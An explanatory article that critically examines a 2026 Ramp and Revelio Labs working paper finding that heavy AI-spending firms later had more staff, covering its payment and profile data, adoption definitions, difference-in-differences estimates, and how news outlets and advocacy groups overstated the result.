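# Do companies that adopt AI heavily add more workers? The Ramp and Revelio Labs report of 2026

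## What did the report claim, and who made it?

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, a working paper published on 30 June 2026, the economists Kharazian, Simon and Stevens found that the firms that spent most on AI per employee went on to have more staff than comparable firms. They matched payment records with employment records for 21,559 US firms, month by month from January 2021 to February 2026. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have argued about whether companies that buy generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request, end up employing fewer people. For most of that time, they could not see which companies were buying it, which the payment records show.

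The Ramp-Revelio report has three authors, two from the payments company Ramp and one from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. It divides companies that adopted AI into heavy adopters, the top third by AI spending per employee in their first three months of using AI, and light adopters, the bottom two thirds. Over the 24 months after adoption, heavy adopters had on average 10.2 percent more staff than similar firms that had not yet adopted, and 12.0 percent more entry-level staff. The authors detected no change for light adopters. Their estimate was 0.6 percent fewer staff, with an uncertainty range from about 4 percent fewer to about 3 percent more. Heavy adopters first showed signs of growth roughly 6 to 12 months after adoption, and the authors guess that companies need that long to work out what the tools are good for.

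The 10.2 percent figure is the average headcount gap between heavy adopters and comparison firms over two years. It is not how much heavy adopters grew, since the comparison firms were growing too. The average heavy adopter had about 27 employees in the month before it adopted, so the gap amounts to only two or three people.

### Ramp and Revelio Labs

Ara Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist, and Ryan Stevens is its director of applied science. Lisa Simon is chief economist at Revelio Labs. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, so it has a line-by-line record of what its customers buy, including AI. Revelio Labs builds its workforce data from public online career profiles. The study needed data from both companies to identify which businesses pay for AI and who works at them.

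Ramp and Revelio Labs both benefit when people talk about a study made with their data, because the attention advertises the data whatever the result. In Ramp's announcement, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian says that nobody had the right dataset until now and that a Stanford paper had cited Ramp's data as the kind researchers would ideally use.

Ramp also has some interest in what the report finds. A company that handles other companies' payments presumably does better when its customers grow and spend more, and the announcement advises business owners who tried AI and saw no gains to "keep at it". But the money at stake per customer is modest. Heavy adopters paid AI vendors an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, or about $900 a month for a firm of 27 people. Ramp's economists have also published a less welcome result from the same records.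 As Kharazian and colleagues recount, Stevens found earlier in 2026 that companies with high spending on online freelancers cut that spending as they took up AI. Ramp's interest is therefore a reason to check the method closely, but not much of a reason to suspect the numbers.

The report is a working paper, which economists circulate for criticism before journal referees judge it. Its authors thank informal readers including Nick Bloom and Martha Gimbel, who have both published their own studies of AI and work. They plan to update the estimates as more companies adopt AI and more months pass.

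### The debate in 2026

The report set out to test forecasts of very large job losses. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had warned that within five years half of entry-level office jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 20 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders had put the possible loss at nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Both figures appear in *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs*, a commentary that ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, wrote to rebut them. Total employment showed little sign of such losses. For Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers tracked the mix of occupations in the United States over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, reasoning that automation at scale would shrink some occupations relative to others. They found no "discernible disruption", as quoted by the television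 station KEYT. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) describes economy-wide employment in Denmark as relatively unaffected, even though smaller firms that adopted AI had cut back on hiring.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the effects on the labor market as uneven and mostly felt in hiring pipelines. A Stanford study of payroll records had found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Herrera's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in May that the company had underestimated how central people would remain, and that Amodei wrote in June that he had never meant to be a "prophet of doom". But in July, nearly 200 economists and researchers signed a statement warning of large-scale job displacement within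 a decade.

### Reading the result

The Stanford payroll study and the Ramp-Revelio report measure different things, though their findings seem to contradict each other. The Stanford economists used AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is doing. Because the score is assigned to occupations, two accounting firms with identical staff have identical exposure, even if one pays for AI every month and the other has banned it. The Ramp-Revelio report measures adoption, meaning whether a company has started using AI, as shown by a run of payments to AI vendors.

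Kharazian and colleagues list other problems with exposure scores. In a comparison of seven scores, computer programmers ranked in the 99th percentile of exposure by one and the 88th by another. Anthropic's researchers found that AI could in theory handle 94 percent of computer and mathematical tasks, but people made meaningful use of the company's model, Claude, for only 33 percent. Still, exposure scores let researchers study programmers at every kind of employer, including companies that never bought AI and are losing business to those that did. Studies of adopters cover only the companies that bought AI, so the two approaches could produce different results and both be right.

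Headcount is the number of people employed at a company in a given month, so it depends on departures as well as hiring. A company with 100 employees that hires 20 people in a year and loses 10 ends with 110, and so does one that starts with 100, hires 10 and loses nobody. Revelio's profiles would allow separate counts of people joining and leaving, but the estimates in the Ramp-Revelio report are all of headcount, or of each group's share of it. A 12.0 percent higher entry-level headcount therefore doesn't mean that companies hired 12 percent more beginners. Some of the gap could come from beginners staying longer, or from slower promotion out of the entry-level grades.

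The biggest difficulty is selection. Companies chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did differ from the rest in ways that affect hiring even if AI has no effect. The median adopter in the Ramp-Revelio sample grew by 6.0 percent in the year before adopting. The median never-adopter, a company that never met the adoption rule in the data, grew by 1.6 percent in the year to December 2024. Venture capital funds had backed 34 percent of the adopters and 9.5 percent of the never-adopters. A startup that has just raised money will probably hire people and buy software in the same few months, so anyone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly attribute the hiring to the software.

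Economists usually deal with this problem by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose company A has 100 employees when it starts paying for AI and 132 two years later. Over the same two years, company B, in the same industry, grows from 200 employees to 240 and doesn't buy AI until afterwards. B grew by 20 percent without AI, and at that rate A would have reached 120 employees. A actually has 10 percent more than that, so the estimated effect of adoption is 10 percent. The difference in size between the two companies doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares only their growth.

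The comparison assumes that A, without AI, would have grown at B's rate. If A raised venture funding the month before it bought AI and B did not, the funding may explain the 12 extra people, and the arithmetic would be the same. To try to make this assumption believable, Kharazian and colleagues compare heavy adopters with firms that became heavy adopters later, using the months before those firms adopted. Both groups eventually bought a lot of AI, so they should resemble each other more than either resembles a firm that never bought any. It is still unclear why some firms bought earlier than others.

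### From the abstract to the headlines

The Ramp-Revelio report is mostly careful in its wording. Its abstract says that companies adopting AI "tend to grow faster following adoption", that heavy adopters account for almost all of this, and that adopters were "already larger, more technical, faster-growing firms". It adds that the gains by sector are "concentrated in Information", the part of the US industry classification that holds many software, internet and media companies. The introduction uses the phrase "associated with". The conclusion is less careful and makes a stronger claim than an association can easily support. It says that some chief executives blame layoffs on AI "even though our firm-level evidence says the opposite".

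The lead author announced the paper in his newsletter the same day under a much broader title, *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026). The subtitle qualifies this ("no promises on your specific job"), and the newsletter explains the spending threshold, the delay and that adopters were already growing faster, but it omits the concentration in the Information sector. The title is also about jobs in general, which a comparison among adopting companies cannot settle.

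In the letter, Kharazian advises young people choosing between two similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, because it is more likely to grow. That could be sound even if AI causes no growth, as long as AI spending is a sign that a company is growing. Kharazian also advises business owners to persist with AI, but that makes sense only if the AI itself produces the gains.

News outlets mostly repeated the stronger claim. By that evening, *AI Isn't Killing Jobs* (Wood, 2026) had "hiring boom" in its headline. TechRepublic, one of several outlets that received the study directly, ran *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals*, whose headline goes on to claim that AI spending "is creating jobs". The story calls the finding "unambiguous". The 21,000 in the headline also makes the result look better supported than it is. Of the 21,559 firms, 15,926 never adopted AI, and the report's preferred comparison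 excludes them. The 10.2 percent figure comes from comparing 1,664 heavy adopters with one another at different dates.

TechRadar's *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, from 3 July, has a fairly restrained title, but its subheading presents the association as causal: "AI adoption is causing companies to hire more workers". The story reports the spending threshold and the delay and warns against long-term predictions, but it doesn't mention selection or the Information sector. Dunham (2026), in *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, published the same day for human resources managers, hedged the causal claim with "may be driving" but described headcount growth as hiring, as Kharazian himself had done in places.

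Slashdot's headline, *Big Companies That Invest Heavily in AI Also Hire More People*, gets the size of the companies backwards. The heavy adopters, where all the growth occurred, averaged 27 employees. The mistake is easy to trace, because both the abstract and the newsletter mention that adopters as a whole were larger than never-adopters, with an average of 144 employees against 104. Light adopters, which averaged 193 employees, account for that difference.

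Some accounts were more careful from the first day. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* claimed only a link, and pointed out that the sums were small and that many of the growing firms were startups or had venture backing, so they had other reasons to grow. In ThePrint's *Companies that invested heavily in AI hired more people* (2026), the report's authors said that the findings do not prove AI leads to more hiring. Kharazian also acknowledged there that the growth was at tech companies and that the research covered only white-collar staff, which excludes, for instance, drivers who might lose work to self-driving cars.

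Lobbyists and policy advocates gave these limits less attention. ITIF concluded from the 10.2 percent figure that AI "complements workers rather than substitutes for them" and that Congress should pursue a national plan to speed up adoption. It described the figure as a comparison between intensive adopters and firms that do not use AI intensively, which is not the comparison that produced it, and did not mention selection or the Information sector.

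NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, used the same figures in *The Companies Betting Biggest on AI Are Hiring the Most* to argue against state proposals to require AI-specific layoff notices and regulate algorithmic management. NetChoice was more candid than ITIF, telling its readers that adopters were a selected group and that the paper had not been peer reviewed. But like ITIF, it left out the sector finding, and it wrote that light adopters "looked no different from firms that never adopted". In fact, when Kharazian and colleagues ran that comparison, they found that light adopters had about 6.5 percent more staff than never-adopters, though they put little weight on the figure because the light adopters had been growing faster before they bought any AI.

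Herrera reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the Stanford payroll study, replied on X in June that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters", in which case employment could rise at the adopters while exposed occupations shrank across the economy. In the same article, Kharazian made a much smaller claim than the one in the newsletter's title, saying that the study had found neither job gains nor broad job losses outside the fast-growing heavy adopters.

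## How did the report identify heavy AI adopters?

Kharazian and colleagues classed a company as a heavy adopter based on how much it paid AI vendors through Ramp in its first three months of regular buying and how many staff Revelio counted there the month before. Both figures have gaps. Those in the staff count matter most for small companies, and the typical heavy adopter is small.

### Payments and profiles

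For each card or bill payment, Ramp has the date, the amount and the merchant, and often the individual lines of the receipt or invoice. The lines help because the merchant's name doesn't always show what was bought. A payment to a cloud provider, for example, could be for ordinary storage or for time on AI chips. Ramp's economists picked out the AI purchases and added them up by company and month.

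The report's list of AI products includes language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, coding agents (programs that write and edit software), image and video generators, and AI research tools. It also includes rented AI chips and API tokens, the units a company pays for when its software calls a vendor's model. Companies can use tokens and chips to run the products they sell. For example, a startup that sells an AI writing assistant pays for tokens whenever a customer uses it, so its AI bill is partly a cost of sales. The report's measure puts that startup in the same group as a company of equal size whose staff use AI for their own work.

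Revelio bases its headcounts on online profiles that list a person's employers, job titles and dates. It counts the people at each company in each month, then applies weights to make up for the kinds of worker who seldom keep a profile. It also places every job on a seven-step seniority scale, and the report counts the lowest two steps as entry-level. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), another study that uses Revelio's data, lists account interns and paralegals as examples of the lowest step, and legal advisers and junior software testers as examples of the next. This category is much wider than first jobs and includes 50 percent of staff at the average never-adopter and 42 percent at the average adopter.

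Kharazian and colleagues linked the two sets of records by web domain, treating a Ramp customer and a company in Revelio's records as one business if their domains matched exactly. When several Revelio companies shared a domain, as a parent and its subsidiary might, the researchers chose the closest match in name and size. Each company in either set could have only one match.

A matched company entered the sample once it had spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp, on any kind of purchase, for six months in a row. After that, a month counted only if the company spent at least $5,000 and had at least five staff. These filters remove companies that barely use Ramp, whose AI purchases would mostly go through other channels. They also mean that a company that collapses drops out of the data instead of appearing as one that lost all its staff.

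The report's data end in February 2026, four months before publication, because people update their profiles late, which makes the newest months unreliable. At about that time, Ramp's index of AI adoption drew on more than 70,000 US businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. After matching and filtering, the report's sample has 21,559 businesses.

### From first payment to heavy adopter

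In the report, a company counts as an AI adopter if it spends at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Its adoption date is the first month of the earliest such run. For example, if a company spends $150 in March, nothing in April, and then $120, $130 and $200 in May, June and July, it adopted AI in May. It still counts as an adopter after that, even if it cancels everything in August.

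The rule screens out one-off trials on a company card, but also a lot of cheap, regular use, since basic subscriptions cost $20 to $30 a month and a company needs four or five of them to reach $100. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked AI payments from the accounts of 4.6 million small businesses. In 2025 the median business that paid for AI spent about $28 a month, and three quarters spent no more than about $90. Most of these paying businesses would be never-adopters under the report's rule. Many of the bank's customers have no employees, though, so the rule should miss a smaller share of AI buyers among companies with five or more staff.

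Companies had to meet two further conditions before they were classed as heavy or light adopters. They had to adopt AI at least three months after qualifying for the sample, and their first three months of AI spending all had to be in the data. The waiting period reduces, but doesn't remove, the risk of mistaking a company that was already buying AI when it joined Ramp for a new adopter. A company that had bought AI on another card for a year, and moved those payments to Ramp some time after joining, would still look like a new adopter.

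The authors then calculated AI spending per employee:

> Monthly AI spending per employee = AI spending in the first three months ÷ (3 × headcount in the month before adoption)

Suppose a company with 20 employees pays AI vendors $600, $700 and $720 in its first three months. That total of $2,020, divided by 20 employees and three months, is $33.67 per employee per month, the same as the heavy group's average. A company with 200 employees and the same bills would spend $3.37 per employee per month, close to the light group's average of $2.78.

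The $100 minimum for adopters favors small companies on this measure. A company of five that spends the minimum spends $20 per employee. At the same minimum, a company of 27 spends $3.70 per employee, which is more than the average light adopter, and a company of 193 spends 52 cents. The "heavy" label therefore partly reflects small size, and a small company can rank high without buying much.

Ramp and Revelio Labs considered other measures, including total AI spending, AI's share of all spending and the number of AI vendors a company used. They preferred spending per employee because it was associated with using coding agents and APIs rather than simple chat subscriptions, and because a company's spending in the first three months was a good guide to its spending two years later. Those reasons are sensible, but all the headcount estimates in the report use this one measure, so it is unclear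 whether companies that were heavy users by another measure grew as much.

Using headcount from before adoption is also sensible, since otherwise a company that hired quickly would look like a lighter user of AI. But the measure then depends heavily on the headcount for a single month. If Revelio missed three of a company's 27 staff that month, the company's AI spending per employee would be too high, which could push it into the heavy group. When the missing profiles appeared, the company would also seem to have grown.

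### The three groups

The figures in this table describe adopters in the month before they adopted, and never-adopters in December 2024.

| | Never-adopters | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Share in tech-adjacent sectors | 25.9% | 50.2% | 63.8% |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
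| Monthly AI spending per employee | none counted | $2.78 | $33.67 |

"Tech-adjacent" means the information sector; finance and insurance; and professional, scientific and technical services. The tech-adjacent share, pay and earlier growth all rise from the first column to the last, and any of them might explain some of the later growth. Among all adopters, 34 percent had venture backing. The report gives no separate figure for heavy adopters, but their small size, high pay and fast growth suggest that theirs is higher.

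Never-adopters had 104 employees on average, but a few big employers pull that figure up. Half of never-adopters had fewer than 27, so many are about as small as the average heavy adopter. Heavy adopters differ from never-adopters less in size than in the kind of business they are in and how fast they were already growing.

The share of companies that adopted AI at all rose with company size, from roughly 13 percent of those with fewer than ten staff to about 40 percent of those with more than 250. It also rose with the proportion of engineers on the staff, until they made up 30 to 50 percent, and then dipped. The report speculates that AI spreads best in a company with enough technical people to set it up and enough other people to find uses for it.

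Heavy adopters did not spend a great deal by the standards of other surveys. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked senior US executives about their companies' AI budgets. Average spending in 2025 was $1,358 per employee, or about $113 a month, but this includes hardware, training and IT support, and a few very large spenders raise the average. More than half of the executives expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, or under $17 a month. The heavy adopters' $33.67 a month was more than a typical company spends but far less than the top tenth planned to spend, which was at least $2,800 a year, or about $233 a month. Heavy spending has risen a lot since then. Among companies paying for AI through Ramp in September 2026, the top tenth spent a median of $813 per employee per month.

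### Why estimates of AI adoption differ so much

About 26 percent of the companies in the report's sample count as adopters. In the Ramp AI Index, a monthly series built from the same kind of payment records, Ramp (2026) put adoption at 55.9 percent of its US customers in September 2026 and has since raised the figure to 56.8 percent (Ramp, 2026). The Census Bureau's latest estimate is 25 percent of US businesses. Adoption was 78 percent in a November 2025 survey of executives. These figures differ because they are based on different sets of companies, different definitions of AI use, and different weights for large employers.

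The Ramp AI Index uses a looser definition than the report, counting a company as an adopter in any month it pays for AI. By that definition, adoption was 46.6 percent in December 2025, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The report's figure of 26 percent comes from data that end two months later, but it requires three months of AI spending at $100 or more and excludes companies that were buying AI before they had enough history on Ramp.

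Ramp's customers are also unusually keen on AI. When Ramp (2025) launched the index, Kharazian conceded that this was "a fair criticism". By the end of 2025, 26.1 percent of small employers that banked with Chase had ever paid for an AI service, while nearly half of Ramp's customers were paying for one in a single month. Part of the gap is due to the larger companies among Ramp's customers. Ramp also serves many startups, and its *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) gives an adoption rate of 80 percent for the venture-backed ones in March 2026, against 50.4 percent overall.

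The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks, and the results have depended heavily on the wording. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In test interviews, some people answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent after the Bureau changed the question to ask about "any of its business functions".

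The 17 to 20 percent that Kharazian and colleagues cite comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and covers December 2025 to early May 2026. It is now out of date, as Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), which reproduces the Bureau's series, shows 24.6 percent for the two weeks to 4 October. The Bureau then changed the question's wording again, because an executive order had renamed artificial intelligence for federal purposes. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. This seems to have made little difference so far, since the next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

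The Census Bureau's headline rate counts every company equally, whether it has three employees or 30,000. The executive survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs, instead estimates the share of workers employed at companies that use AI. The difference can matter because, as *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports, companies with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms but employ only 27 percent of workers, while the 0.9 percent of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56 percent. Large companies are also the most likely to use AI.

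Allen thinks that differences in which companies the surveys reach and how they count them probably explain most of the gap between the surveys. Weighting alone seems to explain less. When Census Bureau researchers weighted their own results by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the rate rose from 18 percent to 32 percent, less than a quarter of the way to 78 percent.

So Allen's other explanations probably deserve more weight. People answering the Census Bureau may think that only substantial use counts, and 10 or 11 percent of them say they don't know. Senior executives know more about what their company does, but they may also feel pressure to report that it uses AI. The 78 percent also covers AI of every kind. The figure in the same survey is 54 percent for large language models, the technology behind most of the products in the Ramp data. In *Firm Data on AI*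 (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported a rate of 69 percent for AI in general.

Kharazian and colleagues wanted to know when each company started paying for AI and how much it paid, which they couldn't have learned from any of these surveys. They don't present their sample as representative of American business.

### What the payments leave out

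A company counts as a never-adopter in this data if its staff use only free chatbots or pay for AI themselves, or if it buys AI only with another bank's card. AI built into other software is even harder to detect. Kharazian believes that Ramp undercounts businesses using Google's Gemini models, because many get them at no extra charge with Google's office software.

Some of the comparison companies must therefore have been using AI. If free and bundled AI affects staffing the same way paid AI does, the groups would be more alike and the measured gap would be too small. The adoption dates will also be late for companies whose staff had used free tools for months before anyone bought a subscription.

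Spending is only a rough guide to use, even where Ramp records all of it. A company of 27 people with a $900 monthly bill may have bought a subscription for everyone, or may have two engineers who run coding agents all day. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US workers about the tasks they use generative AI for and found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it. Use varies widely even among people doing nearly the same job, and average spending per employee doesn't show that variation.

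### How good are the headcounts?

Revelio's profiles cover about two thirds of employed people in the United States, according to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics* (2026). They over-represent office and technical workers, younger people and larger, established firms, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. The data will include nearly everyone at a software company, but may include only the managers at a builder or a restaurant. Revelio's weights can correct for this on average, but they can't show how many people are missing at a particular company.

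Someone who loses a job may leave it on their profile for months, which makes the old employer look bigger than it is. Revelio adjusts for these late updates too. It tunes both corrections to the headcounts that companies publish in regulatory filings, most of which come from companies listed on a stock exchange. Few companies with 27 employees make such filings, so it is unclear how well the corrections work for the heavy group.

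A steady undercount at each company has little effect on measured growth. If Revelio sees 60 percent of a company's staff every month and the company grows from 100 people to 120, the visible count goes from 60 to 72, which is also a 20 percent increase. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (2024) provides some evidence that the undercount is steady. It compared a sample of résumés with the US headcounts of three large companies from 2021 to 2023. The sample consistently included 42 to 46 percent of Microsoft's staff, 29 to 30 percent of Apple's and 24 to 28 percent of SpaceX's. But all three have thousands of employees, so one late profile affects their counts far less than it would a startup's.

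Kharazian and colleagues say that Revelio's weighted data closely follow benchmark statistics, but the only benchmark they name is Revelio's own public series. The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* provides a more independent check. It compares private job estimates, including Revelio's, with official ones and finds that the private figures can reproduce the trend but are not always reliable from month to month, especially in volatile periods. That is mildly reassuring for a study of growth over two years, but the comparison uses national totals, in which errors at individual companies can cancel out.

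Payroll records would be a better test because they include everyone a company pays, including people without a profile. ADP processes payroll for about 26 million US workers, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*. Comparing Revelio's counts with such records for companies of 10 to 50 people would show whether the counts are accurate enough to detect a gap of two or three employees.

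## How much did heavy adopters grow, when, and in which jobs and industries?

The 10.2 percent figure is the average of a gap that started near zero and was still widening two years after adoption. Its size depends a good deal on which companies Kharazian and colleagues included in each month.

### How the estimator works

The report uses a version of difference-in-differences that Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) designed, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, for cases where people, companies or governments start something at different times. Their example was US states that raised the minimum wage in different years.

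The report groups heavy adopters by the month they adopted AI, so all the companies that adopted in March 2024 form one cohort. For each month from adoption onward, it calculates the cohort's average growth since the month before adoption. It then subtracts the average growth over the same period of companies that had not yet adopted but would later become heavy adopters. Finally, it averages all these differences. It does the same calculation separately for light adopters, comparing them with future light adopters.

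The gap for one cohort in one month has this formula:

> ATT(g, t) = average of [Y(t) − Y(g−1)] among companies that adopted in month g, minus the average of [Y(t) − Y(g−1)] among companies that adopt after month t

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", g is the adoption month, t is the month of interest, and Y is the natural logarithm of headcount. With logarithms, growth from 10 employees to 11 counts the same as growth from 100 to 110. The results are in log points, so a result of b means a gap of exp(b) − 1.

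If the March 2024 cohort had grown by 0.29 log points by March 2025, and companies that adopted after March 2025 had grown by 0.10 over the same period, the gap would be 0.19 log points, or about 21 percent. A company that adopted in June 2025 would be in the comparison group until that month, then count as an adopter.

Kharazian and colleagues also adjust for sector, so that a cohort full of software companies isn't compared mainly with law firms. They make no other adjustments, because adding earlier growth and other company characteristics did little to make the groups more alike before adoption. As with any difference-in-differences estimate, the result is causal only if the two groups would have grown alike without AI. Callaway and Sant'Anna point out that this assumption can hold even if companies adopt early because they expect to gain more from adopting. It fails if they adopt early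 because they were going to grow faster anyway.

Most researchers used to handle staggered adoption dates with a single regression, called two-way fixed effects. It gives each company its own baseline and each month its own level, then estimates one effect of adoption for all companies. As Callaway and Sant’Anna (2025) explain in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, this estimate can be wrong because the regression compares new adopters partly with companies that have already adopted. Suppose AI adds 1 percent a month to headcount at two companies after they adopt it, one in January 2024 and the other in January 2025. During 2025 both gain at the same rate, so comparing the second with the first would show no effect. If the first company's gains were speeding up, AI would appear to hurt the second.

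The problem is serious when effects build up over time, as the gap for heavy adopters seems to. Splitting the regression's estimate by month since adoption doesn't fix it, because effects from one month can contaminate the estimate for another, according to Roth's *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024). The newer estimator avoids this by never using a company as a comparison after it has adopted, but it doesn't remove other differences between early and late adopters.

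### The average effects

For heavy adopters, the average effect on total headcount is 0.097 log points, or about 10 percent, with a standard error of 0.022. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample. The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either way, which here is 5.5 to 15 percent. For light adopters, the average effect is −0.006 log points, with a standard error of 0.016. The difference between the two groups is nearly four times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

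Ramp's announcement blurs this difference. Its first key takeaway says that "firms that adopt AI" grew 10.2 percent, then adds that heavy adopters account for all of that growth. If each company counts equally, the average across both groups is only roughly 2.5 percent, because light adopters outnumber heavy ones by more than two to one.

The difference in company size matters even more when counting jobs. Just before adopting AI, the 1,664 heavy adopters had about 44,000 employees in total, and the 3,969 light adopters had about 768,000. The heavy adopters' 10.2 percent gap comes to roughly 4,500 extra jobs, which is canceled by the light adopters' 0.6 percent shortfall of roughly 4,600 jobs. This arithmetic is crude because an average across companies may not hold for the largest ones, and the light adopters' range runs from about 28,000 fewer jobs to 20,000 more. Still, it shows that the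 report's estimates can't establish whether adopters as a whole ended up with more workers than they would have had otherwise.

### The gap month by month

Kharazian and colleagues also report the gap for heavy adopters at particular times after adoption. The fourth column of this table applies each gap to a company that would otherwise have 27 employees.

| Months since adoption | Gap in log points | Gap in percent | Extra staff | Latest adoption month that can count |
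|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.1 | November 2025 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.5 | August 2025 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4 | 2 | May 2025 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 20.7 | 6 | November 2024 |
| 18 | 0.277 | 31.9 | 9 | May 2024 |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57.1 | 15 | November 2023 |

The dates in the last column follow from the report's rules. To be classed as heavy, a company needed three months of AI spending on record by February 2026, so it had to adopt by December 2025. That left no future heavy adopters to compare against in December, so November 2025 is the last month with a measurable gap. The 24-month figure can therefore include only companies that adopted by November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

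A gap of 57 percent after two years is hard to reconcile with the usual description of the result. Ramp's announcement says that heavy adopters "grow headcount 10% over the two years following adoption". TechRadar also reported a rise of around 10 percent during the first two years, and Herrera described the figure as the top spenders' staff growth over two years. The report estimates that heavy adopters' lead passed 10 percent some time between the sixth and twelfth months, but most readers would take these descriptions to mean that the lead was about 10 percent at the end of the two years.

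The average is much lower than the late figures partly because it includes the early months, when there was hardly any gap. But joining the six published points with straight lines and weighting every month equally still gives an average of about 0.19 log points, or 21 percent, twice the reported figure.

The rest comes from recent adopters. When the data ended, the average heavy adopter was only 13.4 months past adoption. A company that adopted in August 2023 can contribute all 24 months to the average, but one that adopted in August 2025 can contribute only its first few. The average therefore includes more data from early months than from late ones, which pulls it down towards the smaller early gaps.

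*Getting Started with the did Package*, the guide to Callaway and Sant'Anna's software, shows how much correctly calculated averages can differ when they measure different things. In its simulated data, the true effect grows by one unit in each period after treatment. Averaging all the cohort-and-month effects, weighted by cohort size, gives 1.66. Giving each length of exposure equal weight gives 1.99, and averaging within each cohort before averaging across cohorts gives 1.49.

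Kharazian and colleagues call their estimate the "simple" aggregate, the software's name for the method that gave 1.66. According to the software's instructions, this method overweights groups treated early, because the data include more of their post-treatment months. Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend the method that gave 1.49 to researchers who must report a single number. If the cohorts in the Ramp-Revelio report followed similar paths, that method would probably give less than 10.2 percent, because each recent adopter would count as much as an early one, despite having only a few months of data.

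There isn't one correct figure for how much larger heavy adopters became. The average is the safest to quote because it uses the most data. The late estimates show where companies stood two years after adopting, but they are weak. According to the report, the 24-month figure is based on fewer firms and has wider confidence intervals. Few future adopters remain to compare these companies with, and any company that failed before its 24th month had dropped out of the data.

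### What "eventually" can mean

The estimate for each month after heavy adoption averages the cohorts of companies that reached that month before the data ended, following the method described in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021). The 24-month estimate therefore covers only a small group of unusually early adopters from the three-month estimate. TechRadar's headline said companies "eventually" add workers, which suggests that a typical company buys AI, waits a while, and then hires, but the estimates don't follow a fixed set of companies through those stages.

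This could make growth look gradual even if no company grew gradually. For example, if companies that adopted in 2023 moved 30 percent ahead within three months and stayed there, while an equal number that adopted in 2025 never moved ahead, the average gap at three months would be 15 percent. At 24 months, only the 2023 adopters would remain in the average, and the gap would be 30 percent.

Callaway and Sant'Anna give a more extreme example, in which the effect shrinks over time in every cohort, but the combined estimate rises because the effect is larger in the earlier cohorts. They address this by keeping the same cohorts throughout. For heavy adopters, that could mean including only companies that adopted by November 2024 and tracking each for its first 12 months. Kharazian and colleagues don't report such an estimate, so it is unclear how much of the rise happened within companies. Probably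 a good part of it did, since the gap grew from 2 percent at 3 months to 21 percent at 12 months, and many cohorts can contribute to both estimates. The later rise is much less certain. The gap widened by 0.089 log points between months 12 and 18 and by 0.175 between months 18 and 24, when the set of companies was shrinking fastest.

The report tentatively attributes the timing to a learning curve: companies need time to find uses for AI, agree on good practices and fit the tools into their work before they can expand. Ramp's announcement presents this as a finding and says that firms "don't increase their headcount until 6-12 months following adoption". That goes further than the estimates support. The gap was already 7.4 percent at month 6, so it must have opened earlier, mostly after month 3. The estimates also measure only how far heavy adopters pulled ahead, so these firms may have been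 growing all along.

The delay may have causes other than learning. Hiring takes time, and new employees may be slow to update their online profiles, so a company that decided to expand on the day it bought AI would still seem to wait several months. The path could also come from a steady difference in growth rates. Roth simulated a treatment with no effect, in a group whose outcome rose by half a unit more per period than the comparison group's, both before and after the treatment. The estimated effects still rose steadily after treatment.

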